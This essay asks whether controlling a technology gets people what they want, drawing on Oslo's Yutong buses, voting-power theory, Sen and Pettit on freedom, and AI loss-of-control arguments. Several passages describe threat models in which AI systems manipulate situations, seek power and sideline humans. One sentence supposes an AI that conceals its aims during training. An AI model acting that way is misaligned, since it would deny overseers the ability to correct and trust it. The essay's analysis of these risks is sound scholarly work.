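# Does controlling a powerful technology get people the outcomes they want?

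## What controlling a technology means, and what getting what you want means

Controlling a technology means being able to decide what it does. The controller can be a person, a company, a state or another machine. Bystanders are people who live with a technology's effects but have no say over it. Most people are bystanders to most of the technologies they depend on. For example, few people who drink tap water help run the waterworks.

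The question of whether control brings people the outcomes they want arises for dams, broadcasting, power stations and weapons. It has become pressing for artificial intelligence (AI) because much of the writing on advanced AI assumes that people will get a future they want if they keep control of the technology, and a bad one if they lose it. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, point out that writers often blur losing control of AI systems with losing the ability to shape the world as people wish. Many texts imply that the first leads to the second without making clear how. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues define control as the ability to set goals and reliably achieve them, which makes success part of control. Under that definition nobody could have control and still fail, so a narrower one works better for testing whether control leads to the outcomes people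 want. In the narrower sense, controlling a technology means deciding what it does, regardless of how things turn out.

### Who controls a city bus

People can control a technology by operating it, owning it, designing it or setting its rules, and these forms of control often lie with different people. In Oslo, for example, the driver of an electric city bus operates it. A bus company owns or leases it, according to EMTA, a network of European transport authorities. Ruter, the public transport company for Oslo and neighbouring Akershus, owns no buses; it buys the service from such companies through competitive tenders, according to its *How we are organized*. But Ruter plans the routes and timetables and writes the contract terms, so it makes many of the rules. Oslo municipality owns 60 per cent of Ruter and Akershus county owns the rest, which gives local politicians indirect control. Yutong,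 a Chinese manufacturer, designed and built more than a hundred of the buses on Ruter's routes.

A designer can keep some control of a technology after delivering it. Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses* describes how the company took a new Yutong bus and a three-year-old bus from the Dutch maker VDL inside a mountain, cut off from outside signals, to look for risks. The VDL bus could not receive software updates over the air. Yutong could reach its bus over the mobile network, through a Romanian SIM card, to run diagnostics and install updates, and this access included the control system for the battery and power supply. Ruter concluded that the manufacturer could in theory stop or disable the bus.

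But Yutong could not drive the bus. Fortune's *Tests showing Chinese-made buses can be stopped remotely prompt Norwegian pullback* (2025) reported Ruter's statement that nobody can operate the buses remotely. It also quoted Movia, a Danish transport company, which took the Norwegian findings to mean that neither a hacker nor the supplier could take control of the bus. Yutong went further and called Ruter's conclusion that the buses could be stopped remotely "technically impossible", according to *Vehicles with OTA Capabilities* (2026), a commentary from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore. The company said its update system has no physical connection to steering, propulsion or braking. In January 2026, British investigators sided with Ruter on what is technically possible, but Britain kept buying the buses because there was no evidence of sabotage. Part of this dispute is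 about the word "control", since someone who can stop a bus controls whether it runs but not where it goes.

Rule-makers can also take control away from designers. Ruter is tightening the security terms for future purchases and delaying incoming signals so that its staff can look at an update before it reaches the bus. RSIS says that in Singapore, only authorised staff on site with a wired connection can update a public bus's software. Passengers control little beyond the stop button, but they still get to work.

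Formal authority over a technology may give people little control in practice. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) discusses "meaningful human control", the principle that people must have the final say over the lethal decisions of weapon systems, and treats the authority to operate a system as insufficient. People who do not understand how an AI system reaches its decisions cannot intervene effectively, even if they have the authority to do so. Control also exists at different levels, as Chin and colleagues stress, and losing it at a lower level need not mean losing it at a higher one. For example, a commuter who switches from driving to taking the bus no longer steers but still chooses where to go.

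### Which wants, and whose

Success here means that people get the outcome they want, whether or not they caused it. It usually comes in degrees, and philosophers and economists use the term "preference satisfaction" for how closely what happens matches what people want.

People can want things because they have the facts wrong. Someone who asks for a drug without knowing that it will make them ill gets what they want and is worse off. In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, Sobel describes an influential response, which is to count only the preferences people would have if they were fully informed, and argues that it is unworkable. *A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare* (2025) answers later objections, including that nobody could feasibly reconstruct such preferences, but concedes that the theories face significant conceptual and practical challenges. The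 Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that few people think well-being consists in satisfying just any preference, though a number of authors defend refined versions of this view.

Whether people who control an obedient machine get what they want depends on which preferences count. They succeed almost automatically if the standard is what they wanted when they decided, since the machine does what they asked, but they can fail badly if the standard is what they would have wanted had they been well informed. A workable compromise is to ask them again once they have seen the result. This avoids guessing what a perfectly informed person would say, although people also get used to things they would once have refused.

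Whether control gets people what they want also depends on which people we mean. *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, a list from the research group AI Impacts, includes the argument that even if AI does what it is told, people who agree today about what is good might, with much more power, choose futures that others would find catastrophic. The list also gives two replies, that human values may turn out to be fairly similar after long reflection, and that the worry applies to anything that empowers people. I think the second reply is weaker than it looks, because a worry can apply to many technologies and still be serious for the most powerful one.

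"Humans keep control" can mean that only a few humans do, so outcomes for the people who control a technology should be assessed separately from outcomes for everyone else. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in the first essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, distinguishes having access to the benefits of very capable AI from getting them. If some people could use AI to cure cancer but choose not to, they still have access. A totalitarian regime that uses its AI mainly for bad ends also has access.

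A test of whether control gets people what they want has to look at outcomes other than control itself, such as food, safety, health and reliable transport. Some people value control for its own sake, and *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) reports the view that losing control of an AI is a psychological harm whatever else follows. That may well be right, but counting control as a wanted outcome would make the link between control and getting what you want true by definition.

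### Four cases

With control and success defined apart, any person's situation falls into one of four boxes.

| | Gets the wanted outcome | Does not get it |
|---|---|---|
| **Has control** | A driver steers home and arrives | King Midas chooses that all he touches will turn to gold, and his dinner turns to gold |
| **Has no control** | An airline passenger lands in the right city | A town lies below a dam that other people run, and the dam fails |

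Midas's power worked exactly as he had specified, and nobody took it from him. He failed because his request poorly described what he wanted. He succeeded if judged by his preferences when he made the wish, but not if judged by his preferences once his food turned to gold.

The passenger has no access to the cockpit. Her success counts as luck in the technical sense, because no choice she made in the air made the difference. It isn't luck in the ordinary sense, since the pilot wants to land too, the airline wants to keep its customers, and regulators can ground them both. Her case is therefore good evidence that the person who benefits need not be the person in control, but it gives little reason to think a flight would go well with nobody competent in control. The townspeople below the dam have as little say as she does. Their situation differs from hers in who has control, how skilled those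 people are, and how far they aim to keep bystanders safe.

### The standard argument about AI

Developers train modern AI systems rather than writing out their behaviour line by line. An algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections in a large network while the network processes billions or trillions of examples, and the developers then reward the outputs they like and penalise others. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 experts, describes this process and states that developers cannot fully predict or control the resulting behaviour. In one experiment it cites, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

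Alignment is the match between what an AI system pursues and what a given person or group wants it to pursue. The report defines misalignment as a conflict with the intentions of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole, depending on the context, so a system can be aligned with the company that sells it but not with its users.

AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority*, which Katja Grace, Nathan Young and Josh Hart wrote in 2024, sets out the usual case for worry in five steps. ("X-risk" is short for existential risk, a threat to humanity's survival or long-term prospects.)

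1. AI systems become much better than people at making decisions.
2. People therefore hand most decisions to AI systems, wherever competence matters.
3. AI systems also take decisions that nobody gave them, because their skill lets them manipulate situations.
4. Once AI systems make most decisions, humans lose control of the future.
5. A future that humans do not control is bad by human values.

The opening example is human driving, which may soon become rare and a disadvantage. The same could happen wherever people now use judgement, even if AI systems don't think better than people, because being cheaper or faster might be enough.

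Some writers distinguish passive loss of control, in which people hand decisions over to AI systems, from active loss of control, in which AI systems take those decisions from them. Carlsmith does not count a voluntary handover as a loss of control. He reserves the term for cases in which AI systems seek power in ways that neither their users nor their designers intended, and end up dominant, with humans sidelined or dead. He thinks a handover could still go badly, but that the debate has too often confused the problem of stopping AI systems from grabbing power with the problem of making sure that things go well if they have it. He also allows that human control could be worse, for instance where the human is a dictator and the AI has better values.

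In *Scenario*, a companion page on malign AI agents, AI Impacts writes that humans losing control in this way "isn't necessarily bad, but is prima facie a very bad sign". The group rates the argument as suggestive but not valid as stated, and offers the counterexample that people already own software far superior to them, which does not generally seem to have disempowered them. A driver still picks the destination, for example, when a route planner makes hundreds of choices about how to get there.

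The software example is evidence against step 4, the move from AI making most decisions to humans losing control, but not against step 5. It also covers only software that carries out its owner's will, and it is uncertain whether a trained system will do that. Ajeya Cotra, whom AI Impacts quotes, compares humanity's position to that of an eight-year-old who has inherited a trillion-dollar company and must hire an adult to run it. The child can't learn from interviews and work trials which candidates have his interests at heart and which only appear reasonable. An airline passenger doesn't have this problem, because other people have checked the pilot.

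### Necessary, sufficient, or only helpful

Step 5 amounts to the claim that human control is necessary for a good future. Those who want to secure that control often also rely on the claim that it is sufficient. The story of Midas is a warning against that second claim. A more modest position is that control raises the chance of a good future, in which case how much it raises that chance matters.

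Suppose that people who control some technology get what they want 90 times in 100, and people who don't control it get what they want 60 times in 100. Control is then neither necessary nor sufficient, but it is associated with a gain of 30 percentage points. If the figures were 62 and 60, control would still be neither, but it would hardly be worth fighting for. A gap also doesn't prove that control caused it, because people with control tend to be richer and better connected, and might have got what they wanted anyway. Calling a loss of control "a very bad sign" has the same ambiguity. A pilot who hands over to a rested colleague is not in grave danger, but one who loses control of the cockpit to hijackers is, largely because of who hijackers are.

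A single clear case of people getting what they want without control shows that control isn't strictly necessary, and a single clear case of failure despite control shows that it isn't strictly sufficient. Neither shows how often such cases occur, and the historical record includes only the cases that someone wrote down. Mathematical arguments and models can show that a conclusion follows from certain assumptions, or that some mechanism could stop a controller from getting what they want, but not whether the real world meets those assumptions. Experiments can measure how much control adds, because the experimenter decides who gets it and keeps everything else the same. However, the stakes are small, and participants don't have to live with the results after the experiment ends.

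For large technologies, the nearest substitute is a natural experiment, a historical event that changed one factor in some places or times and not in others. If a law transfers control of one region's waterworks and leaves the neighbouring region's alone, the later difference between the two regions estimates the effect of the transfer, provided that they would otherwise have developed alike. Most arguments about such studies are over whether that condition holds.

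Deployed AI systems are closest to the subject of AI Impacts' argument. They can be used to test whether control is sufficient, by checking whether companies that design, own and operate a system get the behaviour they want from it. They are much less informative about whether control is necessary, because no society has yet handed most of its decisions to AI and lived with the result. There are only forecasts of what would happen, which are evidence of what their authors expect.

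## Measuring control and success separately

Voting is a good place to learn how to measure control and success separately, because the rule, the votes and the result are all on record. In 1980 the political theorist Brian Barry published a two-part essay called *Is it Better to Be Powerful or Lucky?* He observed that how often people get what they want depends partly on their own efforts and partly on what would have happened anyway, and he put this as an equation:

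success = decisiveness + luck

Barry defined luck as the chance of getting what you want without trying, and decisiveness as how much trying increases that chance (quoted in Lukes and Haglund, 2005, *Power and Luck*). He reserved the word "power" for how much opposition a person could overcome if there were any.

Laruelle, Martínez and Valenciano (2004), in *Success versus decisiveness*, made the equation precise for yes-or-no votes. A voter is successful if the result is the one she voted for. She is decisive if she is successful and switching only her vote would have reversed the result. Luck is success without decisiveness, though they suggest "irrelevance" might be a better name. To calculate the probabilities of success, decisiveness and luck, they need the voting rule and the probability of every possible pattern of votes, which amounts to an assumption about how alike the voters are.

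### Three voters

Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara decide by majority vote, and each votes by tossing a fair coin. Ann is decisive whenever Ben and Cara disagree, which happens half the time. The other half of the time her vote changes nothing, but it still matches theirs in half of those cases. She therefore succeeds 75 per cent of the time, 50 per cent through decisiveness and 25 per cent through luck.

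If the voting rule stays the same but the three always agree, each of them always succeeds but is never decisive, because anyone who switched would lose by two votes to one.

Ingham and Kolodny (2023), in *Is One More Powerful with Numbers on One's Side?*, describe a case in which Ann, Ben and Cara have always voted as a block until Cara starts voting independently of the other two. She then gets her way only half the time. She was never decisive before and still isn't, because Ann and Ben outvote her whenever she disagrees with them. Ann and Ben still win every vote, but each is now decisive half the time, because when Cara disagrees with them, either could change the result by siding with her.

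| | Success | Decisiveness | Luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any voter, when all three toss coins | 75% | 50% | 25% |
| Any voter, when all three always agree | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Cara, after she breaks away | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Ann or Ben, after Cara breaks away | 100% | 50% | 50% |

Cara now gets her way half as often as before, although her decisiveness hasn't changed. Ann is now decisive half the time, but she gets her way no more often than before.

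### When decisiveness settles success

Some specialists have nevertheless treated the two as virtually the same thing. Their reason was a formula that the game theorists Dubey and Shapley published in 1979:

2 × success = 1 + decisiveness

The formula is correct if every pattern of votes is equally likely, as it is when everyone tosses a coin. For any given set of votes by the other people, Ann wins whichever way she votes if she is decisive. If she isn't, her vote doesn't change the result, so she wins with one vote and loses with the other. She therefore succeeds every time she is decisive and half the time she is not, which gives 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75 in the coin-tossing case.

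Laruelle and colleagues proved that this is the only assumption about voters under which the formula holds for every voting rule. If the three voters always agree, for example, the formula gives them a success rate of 50 per cent, but the true rate is 100 per cent.

People's wishes are usually correlated, and this can lead to unjust results. Ingham and Kolodny imagine 2,000,001 white voters and 1,000,000 black voters who vote repeatedly on white supremacy, always along racial lines. Although no single voter is ever decisive, white voters always succeed and black voters always fail.

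The political theorist Arash Abizadeh has argued that each member of such a majority does have more power, because he can count on others to vote with him. Ingham and Kolodny reply that a person's choices can correlate with an outcome without affecting it. In their example, Jones prays for rain only when his newspaper forecasts it. Rain usually follows, but it would have come without his prayers. By the same reasoning, people whose tastes always match those of a technology's owner have no more control over the technology than Jones has over the weather, even if they like the results.

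### Germany and Malta in the EU Council

Laruelle and colleagues applied their measures to voting rules proposed for a European Union of 25 members. The rules were for the Council of Ministers, where the member governments vote on laws. Under the rule from the Nice conference of 2000, a proposal needed 13 states and 232 of 321 weighted votes. The Convention on the EU's future suggested requiring 13 states with at least 60 per cent of the Union's population. Laruelle and colleagues treated all patterns of votes as equally likely so that they could judge the rules separately from the politics.

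| | Germany, Nice | Germany, Convention | Malta, Nice | Malta, Convention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that a proposal it favours passes | 0.063 | 0.379 | 0.039 | 0.243 |
| Chance that a proposal it opposes fails | 0.992 | 0.930 | 0.967 | 0.794 |
| Chance of success overall | 0.528 | 0.654 | 0.503 | 0.518 |

Only 3.6 per cent of proposals would pass under the Nice rule, so a state nearly always gets its way when it votes no and hardly ever when it votes yes. The Convention rule raises the share to 22.5 per cent. Every state succeeds more often under it, but is also more likely to have to accept something it voted against. For Malta that risk rises from about 3 per cent to 21 per cent. Which rule is better for a government depends on whether it cares more about passing laws it wants or blocking laws it opposes.

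Figures for decisiveness don't show this choice, because with coin-toss votes a state is equally likely to be decisive whether it votes yes or no. Its chance of success can still depend heavily on which way it votes. If all 25 states had to agree, a state that voted no would always get its way, while a state that voted yes would get its way about once in 17 million votes. A veto is therefore excellent for keeping things as they are but nearly useless for getting anything new. The maker of Oslo's electric buses had this kind of control, since it could in theory stop a bus but not drive it.

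The figures also show that success can depend very little on decisiveness. By the formula, Germany is decisive in about 5.6 per cent of votes under the Nice rule and Malta in about 0.6 per cent. Germany is decisive roughly nine times as often, but it gets its way only 2.5 percentage points more often. This is partly because a vote has only two possible results, so even a state that was never decisive would get its way half the time by chance. Most technologies can turn out in many more than two ways, and people's chance of getting an acceptable outcome by luck depends on how many of those ways they would accept.

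These figures don't predict how often Germany would have won in practice. Laruelle and colleagues quote the commentator Moberg's complaint that most of the conceivable coalitions are highly unlikely. Moberg also doubted that governments at Nice were seeking decisiveness. He thought they wanted to protect their essential interests together with like-minded countries, whether or not their own vote decided the outcome.

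The same kind of analysis applies to machines. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, treat a deployed AI system as a social choice function, a rule for turning many people's preferences into one outcome. Researchers can then check whether the outcome matches what a given person wants and, separately, whether it would have changed if that person had wanted something else.

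### A controller and a bystander

Votes divide control among many people. Many technologies have one controller and a large number of bystanders, and a simpler model fits them better. Let *e* be the probability that the controller achieves its aim, and let *q* be the probability that a particular bystander shares that aim. The controller succeeds with probability *e*. The bystander succeeds only if she shares the aim and the controller achieves it, which has probability *eq*. For her, being in control instead would be worth the difference:

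*e* − *eq* = *e*(1 − *q*)

This relies on four assumptions:

- The controller is equally likely to achieve its aim whether or not the bystander shares it.
- Failure pleases neither of them.
- The bystander would be just as good at achieving her own aim if she were in control.
- Control costs nothing, and people don't want it for its own sake.

If a capable controller has aims that most people share, with *e* = 0.9 and *q* = 0.8, the controller succeeds 90 per cent of the time and the bystander 72 per cent, so control adds 18 percentage points. If an incompetent controller has unpopular aims, with *e* = 0.4 and *q* = 0.1, the controller succeeds 40 per cent of the time and the bystander 4 per cent, so control adds 36 points. Control adds twice as much in the second case, but the bystander in the first case is much better off than the controller in the second. How much people gain from control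 therefore doesn't show how well things go for them.

The assumption of equal skill matters a great deal. If the bystander in the first case could achieve her own aim only 60 per cent of the time, taking over would reduce her success rate from 72 to 60 per cent. An airline passenger who took over from the pilot would do far worse.

A controller's failure can also please people, as when a burglar can't open a safe. Bystanders who dislike a controller's aim are therefore better off if it is bad at achieving it. If everyone who doesn't share the aim is happy when the controller fails, the bystander in the second case succeeds 4 per cent of the time because the controller succeeds and 54 per cent of the time because it fails. Her total of 58 per cent is higher than the controller's 40.

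The model uses Barry's original definitions, which sometimes divide success differently from those of Laruelle and colleagues. The bystander's *eq* is luck in Barry's sense, meaning what she gets without control, and *e*(1 − *q*) is what control adds. The vote-based version compares the outcome with what would have happened if the same person had chosen differently. Under that version, a dictator who always gets what he orders is fully decisive and has no luck, even if his replacement would have given the same orders. Barry's comparison is usually more useful for judging whether it matters who controls a technology, because it takes into account what the replacement would want.

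Agreement between a bystander and a controller can also end. Lukes and Haglund illustrate Barry's idea of luck with Mexico and Costa Rica. If Mexico's interests happen to be closer than Costa Rica's to those of the United States, Mexico is luckier but no more powerful. They add that the Taliban were lucky for a time, while their interests were compatible enough with America's, and then stopped being lucky. In the model, this is a fall in *q*, which lowers a bystander's success but not a controller's.

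### Living on someone's goodwill

The bystander in the first case gets what she wants 72 per cent of the time. Philosophers disagree about whether that can make her free, or whether she lacks something the percentage doesn't measure. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen argued, in *Liberty as Control* (1982) and related work, that people can be free without exercising control themselves. Pettit (2001), in *Capability and Freedom*, recounts Sen's example of an unconscious patient who would not have wanted a certain treatment. She has no control over what happens, but the doctors do what she would have chosen, although they think it lowers her chance of recovery. "To see liberty exclusively in terms of who is exercising control is inadequate", Sen wrote. According to Queen's University, where he lectured on the subject in 1981–82, he thought this indirect liberty might be a very important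 part of freedom in an interdependent world.

But the patient in Sen's example does influence what happens, because her preference guides the doctors and they would have given her the treatment if she had wanted it. Sen uses "control" to mean making the choice oneself, which is narrower than being able to decide what a technology does. His example shows that people can be free without operating the equipment themselves, but it doesn't show that they are free whenever the people in charge happen to want the same things.

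Pettit agrees with Sen about the patient and insists on that last point. He argues that for a person to be free, things must turn out as she prefers because she prefers it. She must also be able to get the alternative if she wants that instead. Otherwise a prisoner could become free by learning to like prison. Pettit adds that her getting her way must not depend on anyone's favour, a condition he doesn't find spelled out in Sen. Someone who gets her way only while a master is feeling kind has to flatter him or keep out of his sight, and Pettit doesn't think people can make themselves free by learning to put up with that. He does allow for what he calls virtual control, in which a person leaves things alone while they suit her but would step in if they didn't. A householder has this kind of control if she leaves the heating to an engineer but would dismiss him if the house got cold.

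Qizilbash's *Some Reflections on Capability and Republican Freedom* sets out three cases that Sen gave in reply. In the first, a disabled woman cannot leave her house because nobody helps her. In the second, volunteers act out of goodwill and always help her, so she goes out whenever she likes. In the third, she has well-paid servants who must obey her. Sen thinks she is free to go out in the second and third cases. On Pettit's view she is free only in the third, and Sen objects that this puts the woman with willing helpers in the same category as the woman who cannot leave.

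Part of this disagreement is about risk, which people could in principle measure. Suppose the volunteers have a 2 per cent chance each year of losing interest for good. The chance that they are still helping after 20 years is only about two in three, even though the arrangement looks almost perfect in any single year. The third case isn't obviously safer, because servants can resign too and the woman's money may run out.

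The rest of the disagreement would remain even if the volunteers never stopped helping. Pettit would still say that the woman loses something by living at their mercy, and no record of how often she got out of the house could prove him wrong. People who share his view can accept that bystanders often do very well and still want control. Qizilbash suggests a way to count some of this loss when measuring success. If the woman's self-respect requires that she not rely on volunteers, then in the second case she lacks something she values.

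Sen doesn't think getting the best outcome is all that matters either. In *Freedom of Choice* (1987), he considers a shopper who loses every option except the one she was going to pick anyway. Standard economic theory treats her as no worse off, which Sen doubts is reasonable. Her success rate wouldn't reflect the lost options either, because it would still be 100 per cent.

### Power that nobody has to use

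The political scientist Keith Dowding extended Barry's idea of luck to whole groups. He argued that some groups are "systematically lucky", meaning that their place in society brings them what they want without their having to act. His main example is the owners of capital, who seldom need to intervene because politicians who face elections have their own reasons for not upsetting the economy. He also warned that when people are powerless, this doesn't mean somebody powerful is stopping them from getting what they want. Large groups often fail because their members find it hard to organise.

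Lukes and Haglund think that much of what Dowding calls luck is really power. Owners of capital can constrain politicians through their ordinary business, without intending to, because a government's chances of re-election depend heavily on what owners do. A powerful actor can also get its way by not acting, as the United States did when it declined to ratify the Kyoto climate agreement. What looks like luck at one moment often has earlier causes. Income distribution and welfare differ widely between Scandinavian and other capitalist countries, which suggests that political choices had a lot to do with how much power owners ended up with. In their view, calling the result luck explains nothing and hides the people responsible. Similarly, they argue that American workers find it hard to form unions partly because companies can punish them for trying.

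Barry also criticised the idea of systematic luck. Dowding (2003) defended it in *Resources, Power and Systematic Luck*, arguing that his own definitions produce fewer anomalies and give empirical research a better foundation. He had earlier proposed testing whether a group is powerful or only lucky by seeing if it can respond when someone challenges its interests.

That test is sensible, but it helps little when nobody dares to make the challenge. Dowding accepts that politicians may leave business alone because they fear businessmen will intervene if they don't. In the record, someone whose wishes others respect out of fear looks the same as someone who has been lucky.

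Some people who seem to have no control over a technology could exert it if they needed to, which complicates the evidence. Customers can stop buying a product and voters can remove a minister, and the people in charge may serve them well partly for that reason. Studies of whether policy follows public opinion face the same problem. The most convincing examples of success without control are those in which people could not have done anything if things had started to go badly.

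### Wants that the controller has shaped

In the model, bystanders do better when *q* goes up. A controller can raise it by adopting aims that more people share or by changing what people want. Suppose *e* is 0.9 and only a fifth of bystanders share the controller's aim, so 18 per cent can expect to get what they want. If the controller then runs a campaign that raises the share to four fifths, 72 per cent can expect to get what they want, although the technology does the same thing as before. The figure is still 18 per cent if we judge by what people wanted before the campaign.

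An extreme case is the slave in Braham (2004), *Essays on Power, Freedom, and Success*, whose preferences perfectly match his master's. He always succeeds but may have no power at all. Braham also discusses a man who hands his wallet to a gunman and lives. The man got what he preferred, but only among the options the gunman left him. Braham concludes that we should consider where a person's preference came from and the circumstances before calling them successful.

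Controllers can shape what people want without threatening violence. Lukes and Haglund point out that people often stop wanting what they think they can't have, and that censorship can leave them with false beliefs about what is possible. They cite John Gaventa's study of mining in the Appalachians, where mine owners and miners at first fought openly and the miners eventually acquiesced. They see a general pattern in this case, in which the side that wins open conflicts then controls which questions come up, and eventually the losers' wants fit the winners' interests. A survey taken at that stage might find little discontent.

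AI systems could do the same thing faster and person by person. Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, observes that they can change people's choices while responding to them, by recommending, persuading and personalising. A system can become very good at satisfying wants it helped to create, and people's choices are then weak evidence of what is good for them. This argument is conceptual and does not establish how often deployed systems have this effect or how large it is.

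If a technology's controller has changed what people want, they are likely to approve of the results, so asking them only afterward is an unreliable way to judge the technology. It helps to ask them beforehand as well, and to compare people the controller has influenced with similar people it hasn't. A difference between the answers doesn't prove manipulation, since people also come to like things for good reasons, such as having tried them. Another check is whether people still want something once they understand how they came to want it.

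In Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, as Qizilbash recounts, Nora's husband lets her do nearly everything she pleases except eat macaroons, which she hides from him. By the end, she has decided that he arranged everything to suit his own tastes, and that she came to share them or pretended to. When he asks whether she hasn't been happy, she says she never has, and she leaves him.

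## How small the set of wanted outcomes is, and what follows from that

People can rely on luck only if they would accept a sizeable share of the possible outcomes. Many writers on AI think people would be happy with very few of the futures it could bring, and conclude that a good future is unlikely unless somebody steers towards it. This argument assumes that the wanted set, meaning the outcomes a given person or group would accept, is small and that a small set is hard to reach by luck.

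### Measuring a target in bits

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, proposed a way to measure how small a target is. He counts the possible outcomes at least as good as the one that happened and divides by the total number of possible outcomes. The second-best outcome out of eight gives two eighths, or a quarter. Because these fractions are often too small to read easily, he takes the negative base-2 logarithm, which gives the answer in bits. Each extra bit halves the target, so a quarter is 2 bits, one in a million is about 20 bits and one in a trillion is about 40.

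The size of the set of wanted outcomes depends heavily on how much error people will tolerate. Suppose a machine has ten two-way switches and works perfectly only when all ten are right. Only one of the 1,024 possible settings is perfect, so the target is 10 bits. If the owner accepts eight or more correct switches, 56 settings will do, and the target is about 4 bits.

Bits measure how rare an outcome is, not how valuable it is. A contributor to the online discussion *How to measure optimisation power* gives the example of a problem where half of all solutions are worth at least 0.99 on a scale from 0 to 1. One bit is enough to get one of those solutions, and another hundred bits could add at most 0.01. A rare outcome also isn't necessarily hard to bring about. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), an essay on how to improve Yudkowsky's definition, imagines two buttons,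 one that brings about the best possible world and one that delivers a taco. The first outcome is much rarer, but both take a single press.

A bigger problem is that the same set of wanted outcomes can have several sizes, depending on how you measure it. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox. If you draw a triangle with three equal sides so that its corners touch a circle, then draw a straight line across the circle at random, how likely is the line to be longer than a side of the triangle?

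- If you pick two random points on the circle and join them, the answer is 1/3.
- If you pick a random point along a radius and draw the line at right angles to it, the answer is 1/2.
- If you pick a random point inside the circle and make it the middle of the line, the answer is 1/4.

Each method treats its own possibilities as equally likely, and none is correct until someone specifies how the line will be drawn.

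Yudkowsky's measure allows for this, since he defines it relative to what would happen without any steering. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* makes this explicit by replacing the count with a default probability distribution. Two bits then means that an outcome at least this good had a one-in-four chance by default. The commenter with the buttons objects that finding the right default is the whole problem. Getting a taco is likely in Berkeley but unlikely in a desert.

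For a technology, the default could be a random arrangement of its parts or whatever its usual owners would do with it. Almost no random arrangement of a power station's parts would work, but its usual owners would very probably keep it working. Someone who wants to know what they would lose by giving up control needs the second default, which includes the people, habits and laws that would still be there.

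### Is value fragile?

In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Yudkowsky argues that a future will contain "almost nothing of worth" unless it is shaped by something that has inherited human morals reliably and in detail. People now use "value fragility" for the broader claim that strongly pursuing a slightly wrong goal loses most of the value. In the usual examples, an AI's goal leaves out one thing people value. An AI that cared about happiness but not variety might repeat the single best moment forever, and one that cared about everything except consciousness might build a thriving civilisation with nobody conscious to enjoy it.

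Whether small errors are this dangerous depends on whether they are small for every outcome or only for most. Suppose an AI scores every possible outcome within 0.05 of its true worth, on a scale from 0 to 1, and picks the outcome with the highest score. The best outcome scores at most 0.05 below its true worth. The AI's choice scores at least as high as the best outcome does, and its true worth is at most 0.05 below its score. The choice is therefore at most 0.1 worse than the best outcome, however hard the AI searches. Fragility requires errors that are small for most outcomes but huge for a few, and a search powerful enough to find those few.

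Katja Grace, who co-wrote AI Impacts' five-step argument about loss of control, doubts that an AI's values would leave out something important. In the standard examples, someone writes a list of what matters and forgets an item. She compares this to describing a face and forgetting to mention nostrils. A modern machine-learning system learns from examples instead, and its imperfect model of a face nearly always includes nostrils. She expects the errors in learned values to be similarly mild.

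Critics reply that nobody knows how to measure the distance between two sets of values. Two descriptions that look almost identical to a person may be far apart inside a network. Grace's defenders point to images and speech, where networks have learned distinctions that nobody managed to write down. But when researchers search for the picture that most strongly activates some part of a network, even one that recognises things well, they often get noise and meaningless patterns. Together, these findings are good evidence that learning from examples works and that a hard search can ruin the result. Another reply is that an AI that conceals its aims during training will do well whatever those aims are, so training does nothing to keep them close to what its developers intended.

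Grace also questions the assumption that an AI would take over suddenly and keep its initial values permanently. If AI systems gain influence slowly, the outcome depends on whether people can correct them faster than their influence grows. Many things that already exist, such as companies, have aims that don't match most people's, and law and social pressure restrain them. Her critics answer that these restraints work partly because no company is stronger than everyone else combined, and that an AI could gradually become that strong through steps that each seemed worthwhile.

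So people can agree on how far off an AI's aims are and still disagree about whether value is fragile. They will think a given error is fatal if they picture a single unstoppable AI, but only a nuisance if they picture thousands of replaceable ones.

Carlsmith distinguishes two claims. The first, fragility, is that if two agents have thought everything through and still want slightly different things, a future built to suit one of them perfectly would be poor by the other's standards. The second is that people who start out only slightly different will want different things once they have thought everything through. Either could be true without the other. If both are true, your neighbour's ideal future would be nearly worthless to you, and human control would protect you only if you were the one who had it.

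Carlsmith doubts that things are so bleak. He guesses that slightly different versions of one person would often reach the same values through reflection, and he wouldn't be surprised to find other people's ideal futures pretty great. He also gives exceptions to fragility. Someone who mainly wants there to be no suffering would be fairly content with a universe of bare rock. An agent that cares even a little about what others want may be able to satisfy them while giving up little itself. Two similar sets of values usually lead to similar actions until somebody pursues one of them to an extreme.

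### Five factors multiplied together

In *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill express the worry as a simple mathematical model. They use "eutopia" to mean a future nearly as good as any that people could achieve. In the model, the value of the future is the product of several factors, such as happiness, freedom and variety. Each factor is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, independently of the others. Because the factors multiply, a very low score on one makes the total low. For example, a world of happy, free clones could be far worse than a eutopia because it lacks variety.

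With five factors, the average value is ½ multiplied by itself five times, or about 0.03. Half of all futures are worth less than 0.01. Forethought takes the 99.9th percentile, about 0.48, as the best that people could realistically hope for. The share of futures worth at least some value *t* is

1 − *t*(1 + *x* + *x*²/2 + *x*³/6 + *x*⁴/24), where *x* = −ln *t*

Half of 0.48 is 0.24, for which the formula gives about 0.015. So about 1.5 per cent of futures are at least half as good as the best realistic one, a target of about 6 bits.

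This result depends almost entirely on multiplying the factors. If value is instead the average of the same five factors, the 99.9th percentile is 0.87, and 69 per cent of futures are worth at least half of that. The factors' independence also matters. If good institutions or general good sense moved all five together, so that they were always equal, the share would be 13 per cent even with multiplication.

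| How the five factors combine | Average value | 99.9th percentile | Share worth at least half of that percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplied, independent | 0.03 | 0.48 | 1.5% |
| Multiplied, always equal | 0.17 | 0.995 | 13% |
| Averaged, independent | 0.50 | 0.87 | 69% |

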